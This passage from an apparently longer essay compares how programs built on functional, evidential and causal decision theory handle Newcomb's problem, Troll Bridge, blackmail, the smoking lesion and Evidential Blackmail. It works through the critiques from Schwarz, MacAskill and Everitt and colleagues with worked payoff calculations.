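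The author also needs a way to exclude spurious proofs, which involves judging which provable implications an agent should act on. In Newcomb's problem and between identical copies, the chicken rule is enough, and the author needs no further theory of acausal dependence. In Troll Bridge, the rule still lets through an implication that the agent should ignore. To explain why the agent should ignore this implication but act on the proof that one-boxing pays a million, the author would need a notion of dependence narrower than provable implication.

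## Programs that model logical dependence as a graph

A program that searches for proofs treats every provable implication of an action as a consequence of that action, and in Troll Bridge this stops it from crossing a safe bridge. A programmer could instead give the program a graph of what depends on its choice and have it use only those dependences. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this in 2010 as timeless decision theory (TDT). FDT, which he and Soares presented in 2017, develops the same idea. Both start with the causal graphs that CDT uses and add nodes for the results of computations.

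### Why physical causes are not enough

Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, explains the extra points with a story about two calculators. MIRI (2013) announced the paper before FDT existed, although it is dated 2023. In the story, Mayan engineers build a device of cords and pegs that multiplies large numbers, while cartographers in Song Dynasty China build an automatic abacus. The groups have never had contact, but both happen to enter 758,439 × 990,452. Nobody knows the answer yet, so an observer thinks the third digit is as likely to be even as odd.

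In a graph that contains only physical causes, nothing connects the two machines. Seeing the Chinese result therefore leaves the observer's beliefs about the Mayan one unchanged:

P(Mayan digit even | Chinese digit odd) = P(Mayan digit even) = 0.5

This is clearly wrong. If both machines work, the probability should be close to zero.

One might try to repair the graph with a common cause, some shared physical history that explains why both machines multiply. Altair shows that this isn't enough. Suppose the observer inspects both machines and learns that each one multiplies correctly. The common cause now has nothing more to tell her, and the graph makes the outputs independent again:

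P(both outputs | both states) = P(Mayan output | Mayan state) × P(Chinese output | Chinese state)

She still doesn't know the product, so her probability goes back to 0.5. She also can't merge the two outputs into a single node, because one of the machines might have a faulty carry mechanism.

TDT adds a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each machine's output. Altair defines such a logical node as the graph builder's uncertainty about a logical fact. The product is 751,197,424,428, so its third digit is certain to be 1, and the 0.5 described only the observer's uncertainty. When the observer sees an odd digit on the Chinese machine, she updates her beliefs about the product and therefore about the Mayan machine's output.

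A causalist could accept all of this, since it concerns only what to believe. The controversial step is to treat one's own decision as another such fact and then choose by intervening on it.

### The algorithm

A TDT program receives a causal graph of its situation and proceeds as follows:

1. Add a logical node for the output of the program's own decision algorithm.
2. Draw an arrow from that node to the program's physical act, and to everything else that computes the same algorithm.
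3. For each available action, set the logical node to that action, ignore whatever normally determines the node, and recompute everything downstream.
4. Return the action with the highest expected payoff.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a short statement of the theory on LessWrong, describes the third step as a calculation done by surgery on the node for the computation's logical output. Altair points out that EDT, CDT and TDT can all use the same formula for expected utility, but differ in how they change the graph beforehand. EDT leaves it alone, CDT cuts the arrows into the physical act, and TDT cuts the arrows into the logical node above the act.

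Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT in one line:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P holds the agent's probabilities, G is the graph, x is what the agent has observed, and V is the payoff. FDT(P, G, x) appears on the left as the action that the program returns and on the right as the label of a point in the program's own graph. This isn't circular, because the program can use the label without having the value that belongs there. A theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves, so the program doesn't have to run itself to determine its action.

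In Newcomb's problem, the logical node has one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares use a predictor that is right 99% of the time, which they represent with a separate point for whether the predictor is accurate on this occasion. That point has no connection to the program's output. The program then compares:

output set to one-box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

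output set to two-box: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

It returns "one-box". CDT intervenes lower in the graph, at the physical act, so the probability of the prediction doesn't change and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead.

After this calculation the program can be almost certain that it will one-box and that the opaque box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it still shouldn't take the extra $1,000, because it would have to evaluate two-boxing as before, by setting the logical node, which would also change the prediction. The program doesn't believe that any signal travels back in time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare holding the prediction fixed to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

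This is also their reply to the dominance argument. Each theory holds different things constant when it compares two acts. Two-boxing dominates if the prediction stays fixed, but one-boxing does better if the link between output and prediction stays fixed. They conclude that dominance can't decide between the theories, so they instead compare the theories by which agents end up with more.

These programs' best example against CDT is probably Death in Damascus. Death, a perfect predictor, tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, but Death has already written down the city where she will be. An FDT agent supposes that her decision algorithm outputs each city in turn, finds that Death would be there in both cases, and stays to save the $1,000. A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed, so whichever city she expects to be in,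 the other looks safer.

Suppose someone then offers the CDT agent, which values its life at $1,000,000, a truly random coin for $1. Letting the coin choose its city would give it a 50% chance of escaping Death. It refuses, because it already evaluates its options as though one of the cities gave it at least an even chance. That is a terrible decision, and it's hard to see how a causalist could excuse it by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. However, EDT would also stay in Damascus and buy the coin, so the case shows a fault in CDT but not that a program needs logical nodes.

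### Who draws the arrows

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, worked out how to infer the arrows of a causal graph from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say there is no comparable method for arrows that represent logical dependence, and they call this lack perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They wanted an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns what the world would be like if the sentence were true, but they couldn't define one, so they made the graph an input to the program.

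Soares and Fallenstein had already objected that supplying the graph takes as given what a decision theory should derive. Whoever draws the arrows decides what varies with the agent's choice, and the program only does the arithmetic. MacDermott and colleagues hold that FDT needs a formal theory of logical causality, and they know of no experiment that would reveal the effects of a logical intervention.

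Yudkowsky and Soares give some guidance on when one thing depends on another, but their examples are easy because everyone already agrees about them. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her notes depend causally on the calculator, and they would also have been different if the calculation had come out differently. If her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other, since the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

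Suppose the predictor runs a program that is faster than the agent's but always returns the same action. The two programs compute the same function, so FDT's graph should have an arrow from that function to the prediction. But whoever builds the graph first has to know that the programs are equivalent, and no method can establish this for every pair of equivalent programs.

Knowing that the programs agree may not be enough either. Suppose the agent's program compares two sums and takes the action with the larger one, and the predictor makes the same comparison on paper. A careful builder might add a node for the result of the comparison, with one arrow to the program's output and another to the prediction. If the program sets its output to "two-box", it cuts the arrow from the comparison to the output. The prediction still follows from the comparison, so it doesn't change, and the program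 takes both boxes. If the builder instead left out the comparison and drew an arrow from the output to the prediction, the program would take one box. Both graphs correctly describe what the program and the predictor do. To prefer the second graph, the builder needs a reason to regard the prediction as depending on the output, when both depend on the same comparison.

For a predictor that is right 90% of the time, the builder could reuse the graph for the 99% predictor and lower the accuracy to 0.9, which gives the same payoffs as for the scanner. But this assumes that all of the predictor's accuracy comes from following the agent's computation, which a 90% record doesn't establish. Let d be the increase in the probability of a one-boxing forecast when the computation's output changes from "two-box" to "one-box". It plays the same role as Sjölander's Δ, except that Δ comes from a physical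 intervention that an experimenter could carry out.

The value of d is 0.8 if the predictor works through the agent's reasoning but makes random errors, and 0 if it relies entirely on traits that correlate with one-boxing. As with Δ, any value above 0.001 favours one-boxing, so the builder hardly needs to know how large d is once she is confident that there is some real dependence.

In the prisoner's dilemma she has to be more precise. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, let a be the probability that the other player cooperates if the program's output is "cooperate", and b the probability if its output is "defect". The expected payoff is 2a for cooperating and 3b + (1 − b) = 1 + 2b for defecting, so cooperating is better only if a − b is greater than one half.

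Two opponents may each make the same move as the program 90% of the time, yet the program should cooperate with the first and defect against the second. The first runs the same program but makes the opposite move one time in ten, so a − b is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The second runs the same program in only 40% of cases and otherwise follows a fixed habit that usually happens to match, so a − b is 0.4.

**A trait that goes with the choice.** Altair uses toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that people can catch from cats. Suppose, as some researchers have speculated, that it makes people fonder of cats as well as sometimes making them ill. Let s be the pleasure of adoring cats and B the harm of the illness. EDT, applied to these correlations, recommends adoring cats only if

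s/B > P(ill | adores cats) − P(ill | does not)

If the illness is a hundred times as bad as the pleasure is good, the agent gives up cats if fondness for them is associated with a rise of more than one percentage point in the chance of illness. This is the kind of reasoning Nozick called "perfectly wild." In a TDT graph, the program's output has an arrow to the act but none to the parasite, so a TDT agent enjoys the cats.

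It is less obvious how the parasite could affect a decision that the program calculates. Yudkowsky and Soares face the same problem with their smoking lesion, and suggest that the lesion changes what the agent wants. The agent might then be running either of two functions, one for agents who like smoking and one for agents who don't, and it can't tell which. If p is the probability that it is running the first, smoking is better by p × $1,000, since setting that function's output never changes who has the lesion. But they think the story is badly confused and advise philosophers to drop it. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion among them.

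William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), questions the distinction between a trait that correlates with a choice and a predictor of that choice. Suppose some physical condition makes people likely to one-box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT recommends two-boxing, since the case is like the smoking lesion problem. Now suppose instead that a person checks for the condition and puts the money in the box when she finds it. She sounds like a predictor, so FDT would presumably recommend one-boxing, but it seems arbitrary that her checking should change the recommendation.

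A defender of FDT can reply that this person isn't computing the agent's decision function. She is like the predictor who reads the maker's name on the case, and FDT should two-box against her too. I think that is the right reply for FDT to make in this case, though it leaves

 open what to say about a predictor who works through part of the agent's reasoning and guesses the rest from its traits.

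In one of their examples, Yudkowsky and Soares extend the arrows to the decisions of ten agents, who can each pay $1,000 to vote and who each get $1,000,000 if all ten do. CDT agents stay at home unless they already expect the others to vote. FDT agents who know that they are all FDT agents vote, because each treats the ten decisions as outputs of the same reasoning. If the builder is less sure of this, she could suppose that each of the other nine follows the agent's output with probability d, independently, and otherwise stays at home. FDT does not provide a value for d, and voting pays only if d⁹ × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000, which requires d to be above about 0.46.

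### Supposing that a function returned something else

Even with a complete graph, setting the logical node to an action that the program doesn't return means supposing something mathematically false. In his 2018 blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Schwarz explains why this troubled him when he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. When mathematicians suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime, in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked like that, two-boxing would lead to an empty box, a full box, and a box containing a round square.

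Schwarz also doubts that an agent's probabilities would remain coherent. The agent presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while it supposes that its function returns "two-box". If the function actually returns "one-box", those axioms imply that the supposition is false, so the agent is certain of both the axioms and something that contradicts them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected-utility maximisation from conditions on preference and belief, covers FDT as well as CDT. Schwarz replies that the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

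He also asks how much else should change when an agent supposes that FDT returns a different output. Suppose FDT returns B in one problem and B′ in another. If the agent supposes that FDT returns A in the first, may it still assume that FDT returns B′ in the second? If not, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated the general worry and call it technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. A program only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the program's own output were different. They also argue that CDT has a similar problem in a deterministic world, where a physical agent can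 take only one action but still has to imagine taking the others.

The comparison with mathematicians works best while the program is still deciding, because it doesn't yet know its output. It works less well once the program is nearly certain it will one-box but still has to evaluate two-boxing. The comparison with CDT is also imperfect, because a different physical act would require different laws or a different past but would not contradict arithmetic.

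The graph avoids contradiction by leaving out the axioms of arithmetic, which could conflict with the supposed output. If its only points are the output, the act, the prediction and the payoff, the program can set the output to either action and get ordinary probabilities for the rest. This works for a small problem. Because it relies on leaving things out, the builder's choice of points matters a lot, as with the comparison that the predictor made on paper.

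### Which function a machine computes

MacAskill's most basic objection is that there may be no fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that differs only in showing a minus sign when the first doesn't and omitting it when the first does. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If the foreigners use the sign for positive numbers, both machines compute the same answers and display them differently. MacAskill thinks the machines are just two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how people interpret the displays.

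A graph builder can handle this example by drawing arrows from the sum to both displays and recording that the second reverses the sign. She needn't decide whether the algorithms are the same, because an arrow only requires that one thing varies with another in some definite way. The same method works for a predictor that writes "2" for one-boxing.

The answer is incomplete, because with a sufficiently elaborate translation one could read almost any process as computing almost anything. A builder has to exclude translations that perform the computation themselves, and she also has to decide what counts as the agent's function. Two programs might give the same output on Newcomb's problem and different outputs on everything else, or differ only on one input that neither will ever receive. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they remain agnostic about what computations ultimately are and speak of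 a common function only to simplify the exposition.

### Refusing a blackmailer who has already written

Critics also object to what FDT recommends when the graph is clear. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless the agent pays $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment from an agent who would refuse with probability 0.0009. An FDT agent compares:

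output set to pay: lose $1,000

output set to refuse: lose 0.0009 × 1,000,000 = $900 on average

It therefore refuses to pay, even after it has received the letter and the program is running. It would pay if her error rate were above one in a thousand.

Schwarz finds this insane. In his version, paying costs $1, refusing means ruin, and the agent knows it will never face a similar situation again. He says it is irrelevant that an agent who refuses to pay would probably not have received the letter, because the agent can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

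Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among agents who have received the letter, those who follow CDT lose much less. FDT looks better only if one also counts how often each kind of agent gets blackmailed. He accepts that an engineer might reasonably count this when designing an agent for its whole lifetime. But the engineer could get a similar result by giving a CDT agent different preferences, such as enough pride that it would rather see both itself and the blackmailer harmed than pay.

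The same trick works in Schwarz's prisoner's dilemma between twins. If both stay silent, they serve one year each, and if both confess, they serve five each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose each twin minds the other's years as much as her own. If the other twin stays silent, silence leads to a total of 2 years and confessing to 10. If the other confesses, the total is 10 either way. Silence is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so the twins need no theory of acausal dependence to cooperate. Schwarz would build this kind of agent for a world like ours. It would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that problem practically never arises.

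His Procreation case is meant to show FDT doing worse over a whole life. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not at all. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born. So FDT recommends having them, and he is miserable, while a CDT agent in his place would be childless and content.

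The comparison depends on giving the CDT agent a father who followed FDT. If the father had followed CDT in the same situation, he would have had no children, and the contented son would not exist. But a designer who is building only the son can't change the father's past choice, so she should prefer a son who follows CDT. FDT gives her the wrong program here because its graph has arrows from the function to everyone who computes it, including people her choice of program can't affect.

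### Doing without impossible suppositions

Schwarz asks why FDT doesn't use a more ordinary supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". That supposition could be true, since some possible agents do choose A. It also gives the answer FDT's supporters want in Newcomb's problem, because a predictor who examined a different kind of agent would have made a different forecast.

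Yudkowsky and Soares consider a related variant of FDT, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function, and then imitates the best one. They think this gains nothing, because the predictor examines the function the agent really has, so the agent must still imagine that everyone who predicts that function treats it as though it behaved like another. This objection is right about a twin in another room, whose program would stay the same if the agent used a different one. But it seems too quick for a predictor who scans the agent itself, since the scan would then find the different function. Schwarz's supposition is close to MacDermott and colleagues' physical reading of an intervention on the agent's rule. Both lead the agent to one-box and to defect against a twin.

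Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, describes two other ways to avoid the problem in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020). She imagines a robot that learns its source code, takes action X, and later runs the code and confirms that it returns X. If the robot still believes that it could have taken Y, that belief seems to require a possible world in which the same code returns Y, and no such world exists.

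One response is to deny that there are any facts about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. A builder who accepts this can stop looking for the true arrows in the graph. But she still has to specify how the program scores the actions it won't take, and choose that scoring rule for some other reason, such as how much money the program earns by using it.

Taylor's other proposal, policy-dependent source code, holds that if the robot had taken Y, it would have had different code. The world in which it takes Y then contains no contradiction, and a predictor who read the code would have read different code and made a different forecast. Taylor later doubted the proposal. One difficulty is that a robot that has already inspected its code must suppose that it would have seen something different. Another is that the proposal doesn't by itself determine whether the twin's code would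 also have been different.

Demski's subjective account would make the arrows part of what the agent believes. The builder would then not have to draw the right graph before the program runs, but the program would see the results only of the actions it takes. If its graph has no arrow from its output to the prediction, it two-boxes, finds the opaque box empty, and becomes more confident that the next one will be empty too. Since it never one-boxes, it never finds the million that would show that the arrow was missing.

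## Programs that condition on their own action

A builder who can't tell which arrows belong in the graph could do without one. Run as software, EDT needs only a joint probability distribution, which is a table giving a probability to every combination of the program's own action and the state of the world. For the scanner that is right 90% of the time, a program with no idea yet what it will do might start from this table:

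| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Two-boxing | 0.05 | 0.45 |

To evaluate one-boxing, the program discards the second row and rescales the first to sum to 1. The box is then full with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so one-boxing is worth $900,000. The same steps on the second row give $101,000 for two-boxing, so the program returns "one-box".

The table doesn't record why full boxes go with one-boxing. The builder could fill it in the same way whether the predictor is a simulator, a theorem prover or an exact copy of the program. The probability the program assigns to one-boxing also doesn't affect the expected value of either action. If that probability is 99%, for example, the first row becomes 0.891 and 0.099 and the second becomes 0.001 and 0.009, but the expected values stay the same.

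Ahmed argues in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) that EDT is simpler than CDT because it doesn't rely on information about causes, an advantage that would matter to someone building a decision algorithm. *Evidential and Causal Decision* gives a formula on which an act has the same evidential value however the possible states are divided. EDT therefore values each act the same under both of Nozick's ways of dividing the states, even though the choice between them determines whether the dominance argument applies.

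CDT is more sensitive than EDT to how the builder sets up the problem. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the agent's situation using a hidden state s, which the agent can't see and its action a doesn't affect. EDT weights each hidden state by P(s | a), and CDT weights it by P(s). A modeller can merge all the hidden states into one and treat the remaining uncertainty as chance, without changing the probabilities of any actions or outcomes. EDT's choices stay the same, but CDT now agrees with EDT, even where the two used to conflict. The builder of a CDT program must therefore decide which uncertainties belong in the hidden state, and Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding.

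EDT can also save an agent money. In one of their examples, an agent can pay $300,000, before the prediction is made, for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it two-boxes. A CDT agent signs, one-boxes and ends up with $700,000. An EDT agent facing a 99% predictor declines, because it expects to one-box anyway, and gets $990,000 on average.

### Actions with probability zero

The rescaling step divides by the total of a row. If the program is certain that it will one-box, the second row adds up to zero, so the value of two-boxing is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this is normal for a deterministic program with an accurate enough description of itself and its surroundings. CDT avoids the division because it sets the action by intervention, however unlikely the action was. The AI researcher Christiano had already published an argument for EDT, but in *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018) he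 counts this as an important argument against it.

*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* shows how a program's certainty about its own action can lead to a bad choice. A program that knows its own source code can take $5 or $10, and its model of the world gives probability 1 to its taking the $5. Its estimate for taking the $10 is then meaningless, because it conditions on an event with probability 0. Depending on how the rest of the code handles that estimate, the program may always take the $5, which makes the model accurate. This failure is similar to the one that spurious proofs can cause in the proof-searching agent, but it requires only that the program be certain of its action, not an unusual theorem.

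The obvious fix is to give every action a small positive probability. Everitt and colleagues require this of the agent's model, even though the agent's policy is deterministic. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* takes a related approach and defines each missing value as the limit when such small probabilities shrink to zero.

However, the builder also has to specify what would make the unlikely action happen. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that is almost certain to take a bad action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Suppose the bad action pays $5 and the best pays $10, but a program hit by cosmic rays needs a $20 repair. Conditional on taking the best action, the program expects to have been hit and to lose $10 overall, so it takes the $5. The $10 action now has a well-defined value, but that value includes the cost of an accident that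 the action doesn't cause.

A random number generator unconnected to anything else would remove that correlation. If the generator very rarely replaces the program's choice, the $10 action pays $10 and the program takes it. But the same generator makes the program two-box in Newcomb's problem and lose the million. Suppose the predictor forecasts the code's output but not the generator's. If the program is certain that its code will return "one-box", it will two-box only if the generator intervenes. The box is still full in that case, so two-boxing pays $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than one-boxing. If the program is certain that its code will return "two-box", the box is empty either way and two-boxing again pays $1,000 more. To get the million, the builder needs errors that the predictor would have foreseen. To choose between the two kinds of error, she has to decide whether the forecast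 should vary with the action.

### The smoking lesion and self-knowledge

Even when every action has a positive probability, EDT can recommend an action because of a correlation that the agent should ignore. The standard example is the smoking lesion, where EDT recommends against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion, although abstaining would not prevent the lesion or the cancer it causes.

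Everitt and colleagues prefer the version with the parasite and the cats, since everyone knows that real smoking does cause cancer. Half the population has the parasite, which costs its host 10 units of utility. Petting a kitten is worth 1. Infected people pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2, so by Bayes' rule:

EDT, petting: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

EDT, not petting: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

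CDT keeps the probability of infection at one half for both actions, which gives expected utilities of −4 for petting the kitten and −5 for not petting it. A CDT agent therefore pets the kitten, while an EDT agent leaves it alone.

The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT by asking how the lesion could affect a deliberate choice. Presumably it works through something like a craving. If the agent notices the craving, she already has the bad news, and whether she then smokes tells her nothing more. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Suppose that the parasite works only by making its hosts fond of cats, that 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people are fond of them, and that an agent knows she is fond of them. Her chance of infection is 0.8 whatever she does:

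petting: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

not petting: 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = −8

She pets the kitten, and she has used no causal information in the calculation.

In a more everyday case from Ahmed, someone wakes up without a working clock and wonders whether to run to work. Most people who run to work are already late, and they run because they know it. She doesn't know the time, so her running is not evidence that she is late, and EDT doesn't recommend walking.

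The defence requires the agent to know about everything that influences its choice. A program may meet this requirement more easily than a person, because it can read its own code and data. But suppose a program takes its utilities from a file it cannot inspect, and whatever wrote the file also affects the payoffs. Each action then gives the program evidence about the file, so the correlation between action and payoffs remains. The builder can fix this by letting the program read the file.

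This self-knowledge has a drawback in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor used only the program's utilities and the program can read them too, the program can work out the forecast before it chooses. Its choice then gives no further evidence about the box, so EDT two-boxes. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) describes tickles and related devices as attempts to reconcile EDT with CDT, but a builder who chose EDT to get the million may not want the two theories reconciled. Critics have argued that these attempts failed. Khan extends a newer attempt by Simon Huttegger, which uses a theory of how agents deliberate.

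### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein constructed a problem that self-knowledge does not solve. A program that trades on the stock market assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has the program's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. He finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the program would pay him $100 million on receiving a certain message. He sends the message if, and only if, there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and it would not pay. The message explains this procedure and asks for the money.

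| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Program that would pay | Gets the message, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million |
| Program that would refuse | No message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150 million |

A program that follows EDT and receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. But its willingness to pay is the reason it usually gets the message. Averaged over both columns, the expected losses are:

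paying program: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million

refusing program: 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million

The scandal is equally likely for both programs, so the program that pays gets nothing in return. LessWrong's *termite dilemma* has the same structure, with a demand for $1,000 and a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. Yudkowsky objects there to calling the case blackmail, and the sender indeed doesn't threaten to do anything.

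The tickle defence needs a fact that the program can learn before choosing and that makes its choice uninformative about the scandal. In the lesion case, the craving is such a fact. Here the correlation comes from the researcher's rule for sending messages, so it holds whatever the program knows about its own desires. Even if the program is 99% sure that it will refuse, given the message, paying still implies that there is no scandal and refusing implies that there is one. The same holds for every probability strictly between 0 and 1. Complete certainty would end the correlation, but then the other action would have no value to compare.

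An evidentialist could answer with the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, which Ahmed endorses for Newcomb's problem. Among programs that have received the message, those that pay end up richer, because they lose $100 million while those that refuse lose $150 million. Refusing looks better only if one also counts the programs that received no message. Schwarz made the same complaint about FDT's refusal to pay a blackmailer.

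An evidentialist could also separate the act from the disposition, as causalists do in Newcomb's problem. Before any message arrives, an EDT program would pay up to $99.6 million for a way to bind itself to refuse. On this view, the program should bind itself if it can, and if it hasn't, it should pay once the message arrives. This position is consistent, but a builder who accepts it still has to build the refusal into the program herself.

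Some philosophers doubt that comparing winnings can settle which decision theory is right. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) gives a case with several stages of choice in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* holds that Newcomb's problem supports CDT while some of Ahmed's examples support EDT, and proposes a third theory that holds fixed the facts a decision doesn't causally affect.

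A builder can learn more from a small change to the story than from either answer. Suppose the researcher writes to every program and starts the scandal himself if and only if he predicts a refusal, and nothing else can start one. Then a program that would pay loses $100 million and one that would refuse loses $150 million, so the builder should want hers to pay, as EDT does and CDT does not.

In both stories, once the message has arrived, paying goes with no scandal and refusing goes with a scandal. The program can read which procedure the researcher followed, but EDT uses only the conditional payoffs, which are the same in both. EDT must therefore act the same way in both, although the builder wants the program to refuse in the first and pay in the second. The stories differ in what the program would have believed before the message arrived. In the first, the chance of a scandal was 0.4%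 for payers and refusers alike, while in the second it depended entirely on whether the researcher was examining a payer or a refuser.

### Conditioning on the next action or the whole plan

If a program acts more than once, its designer also has to choose how much of its behaviour it conditions on. Everitt and colleagues define two versions of sequential EDT. The action version conditions on the action it is about to take, and the policy version conditions on its entire plan for the future. CDT doesn't split in this way, because intervening on a later action gives no evidence about anything earlier.

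To show the difference, they add a doctor to the kitten problem. At the start, the agent can pay 4 units to have any parasite removed. If it doesn't pay, an infected agent meets a kitten with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill at once, while a healthy agent always meets a kitten. Both versions would leave the kitten alone.

The action version conditions only on skipping the doctor, which is no evidence about the parasite. It expects to fall ill at once with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Otherwise it will meet a kitten and leave it alone, after which it will put the chance of infection at 1 in 21:

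0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (1/21) × (−10) ≈ −4.3

This is worse than −4, so it sees the doctor. The policy version also conditions on its plan not to pet the kitten, and so puts the chance of falling ill at once at 10/31:

(10/31) × (−10) + (21/31) × (1/21) × (−10) ≈ −3.5

The agent stays at home because, as Everitt and colleagues explain, even before it meets any kittens, it treats its plan to leave them alone as evidence that it is healthy.

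That result depends, oddly, on the probability the program assigns to a choice that has no effect. To condition on a plan, the program discards every history that contradicts the plan. In this model, an agent that has already fallen ill still makes a second choice, which changes nothing, and it picks each option with probability one half. Conditioning on the plan therefore discards half of the histories in which the agent falls ill at once. If ill agents always made the choice named in the plan, the program would keep all of those histories, staying at home would be worth about −5.1, and the policy version would see the doctor too.

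*Conditioning on Conditionals* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a similar difficulty for an EDT agent that tries not to update on its observations but still wants to condition on taking a certain action given those observations. The statement "if I see this, I do that" is also true if the agent never sees "this", so conditioning on it can change the agent's beliefs about what it will see.

The two versions also disagree about how much it is worth to avoid information. If the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing, both versions decline, because they know they would take both boxes after looking. With a 99% predictor, both value declining at $990,000. The action version values looking at $501,000, because the decision to look is no evidence about what the box contains. The policy version values looking at $11,000, because a plan to look and then take both boxes is evidence that the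 opaque box is empty. The action version would therefore pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking, and the policy version up to $979,000.

### Where the numbers in the table come from

EDT's decision rule leaves the question of dependence to whoever fills in the probability table. In Everitt and colleagues' model of Newcomb's problem, an agent whose box is full one-boxes with probability 0.99. In their model of the parasite problem, an infected agent pets the kitten with probability 0.8. EDT uses both numbers in the same way. A builder who wants a program that one-boxes and also pets the kitten has to change the 0.8, on the grounds that a parasite doesn't influence what this program calculates. The builder then makes the judgement about predictors and genes that a theory of acausal dependence was supposed to provide.

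Data won't always supply the right probability. Suppose doctors gave a drug to the sickest patients, so 20% of those who received it died, compared with 5% of those who did not. If the hospital's records don't include how sick each patient was, a program that copies these frequencies into its table will withhold a useful drug. A defender of EDT can fairly reply that the program isn't one of those doctors, so 20% is the wrong probability for a patient whom the program chooses to treat. But the builder can't see this without knowing why the treated patients died more often.

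A similar choice arises with logical facts. A program facing its exact copy needs a probability table in which the two outputs always match, but it must remain uncertain of what that output is. An ideal reasoner would already know every mathematical fact, including what its own code returns, so conditioning on any other output would again mean dividing by zero. For a copy, the builder can easily write such a table. For a predictor that follows part of the program's reasoning, the builder needs a number for how much the forecast varies with the output, as the builder of an FDT graph did.

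She is best off when many programs like hers have already faced the same predictor. Even then, if her program is deterministic, its past runs provide data for only one row of the table. She has to fill in the other row using programs that chose differently, and she must decide whether they resemble hers in the respects that the predictor examines.

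## Choosing a whole policy instead of a single action

The program in Evidential Blackmail waits for the message and then evaluates what paying would indicate. It would have lost far less if it had chosen in advance how to respond to such messages. EDT's use of evidence only partly explains the loss, because a program can predict exactly what each action will lead to and still do badly by choosing after making an observation.

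### Looking before choosing

Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if it expects that the program, on seeing the money there, would take only that box. It is right 90% of the time about what a program would do in that situation. The program has four possible policies, with these average payoffs before the scan:

| If the second box is full | If the second box is empty | Average payoff |
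|---|---|---|
| Take it alone | Take both | $900,100 |
| Take it alone | Take it alone | $900,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $101,000 |
| Take both | Take it alone | $100,100 |

If the program looks in the box before deciding, it compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 when the box is full, and $1,000 with nothing when it is empty. Either way it takes both boxes. Both comparisons are correct, and EDT agrees with CDT about them, since the program learns nothing more from its choice about money it can already see. But taking both boxes in both cases is the third policy, which is worth $101,000. How often the program sees a full box depends on what it would do if it saw one, and a comparison made after looking leaves this out.

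The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case with the same structure. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a lift to town if she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. He can't enforce the promise, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she means it. If dying counts as losing $1,000,000, her average results are:

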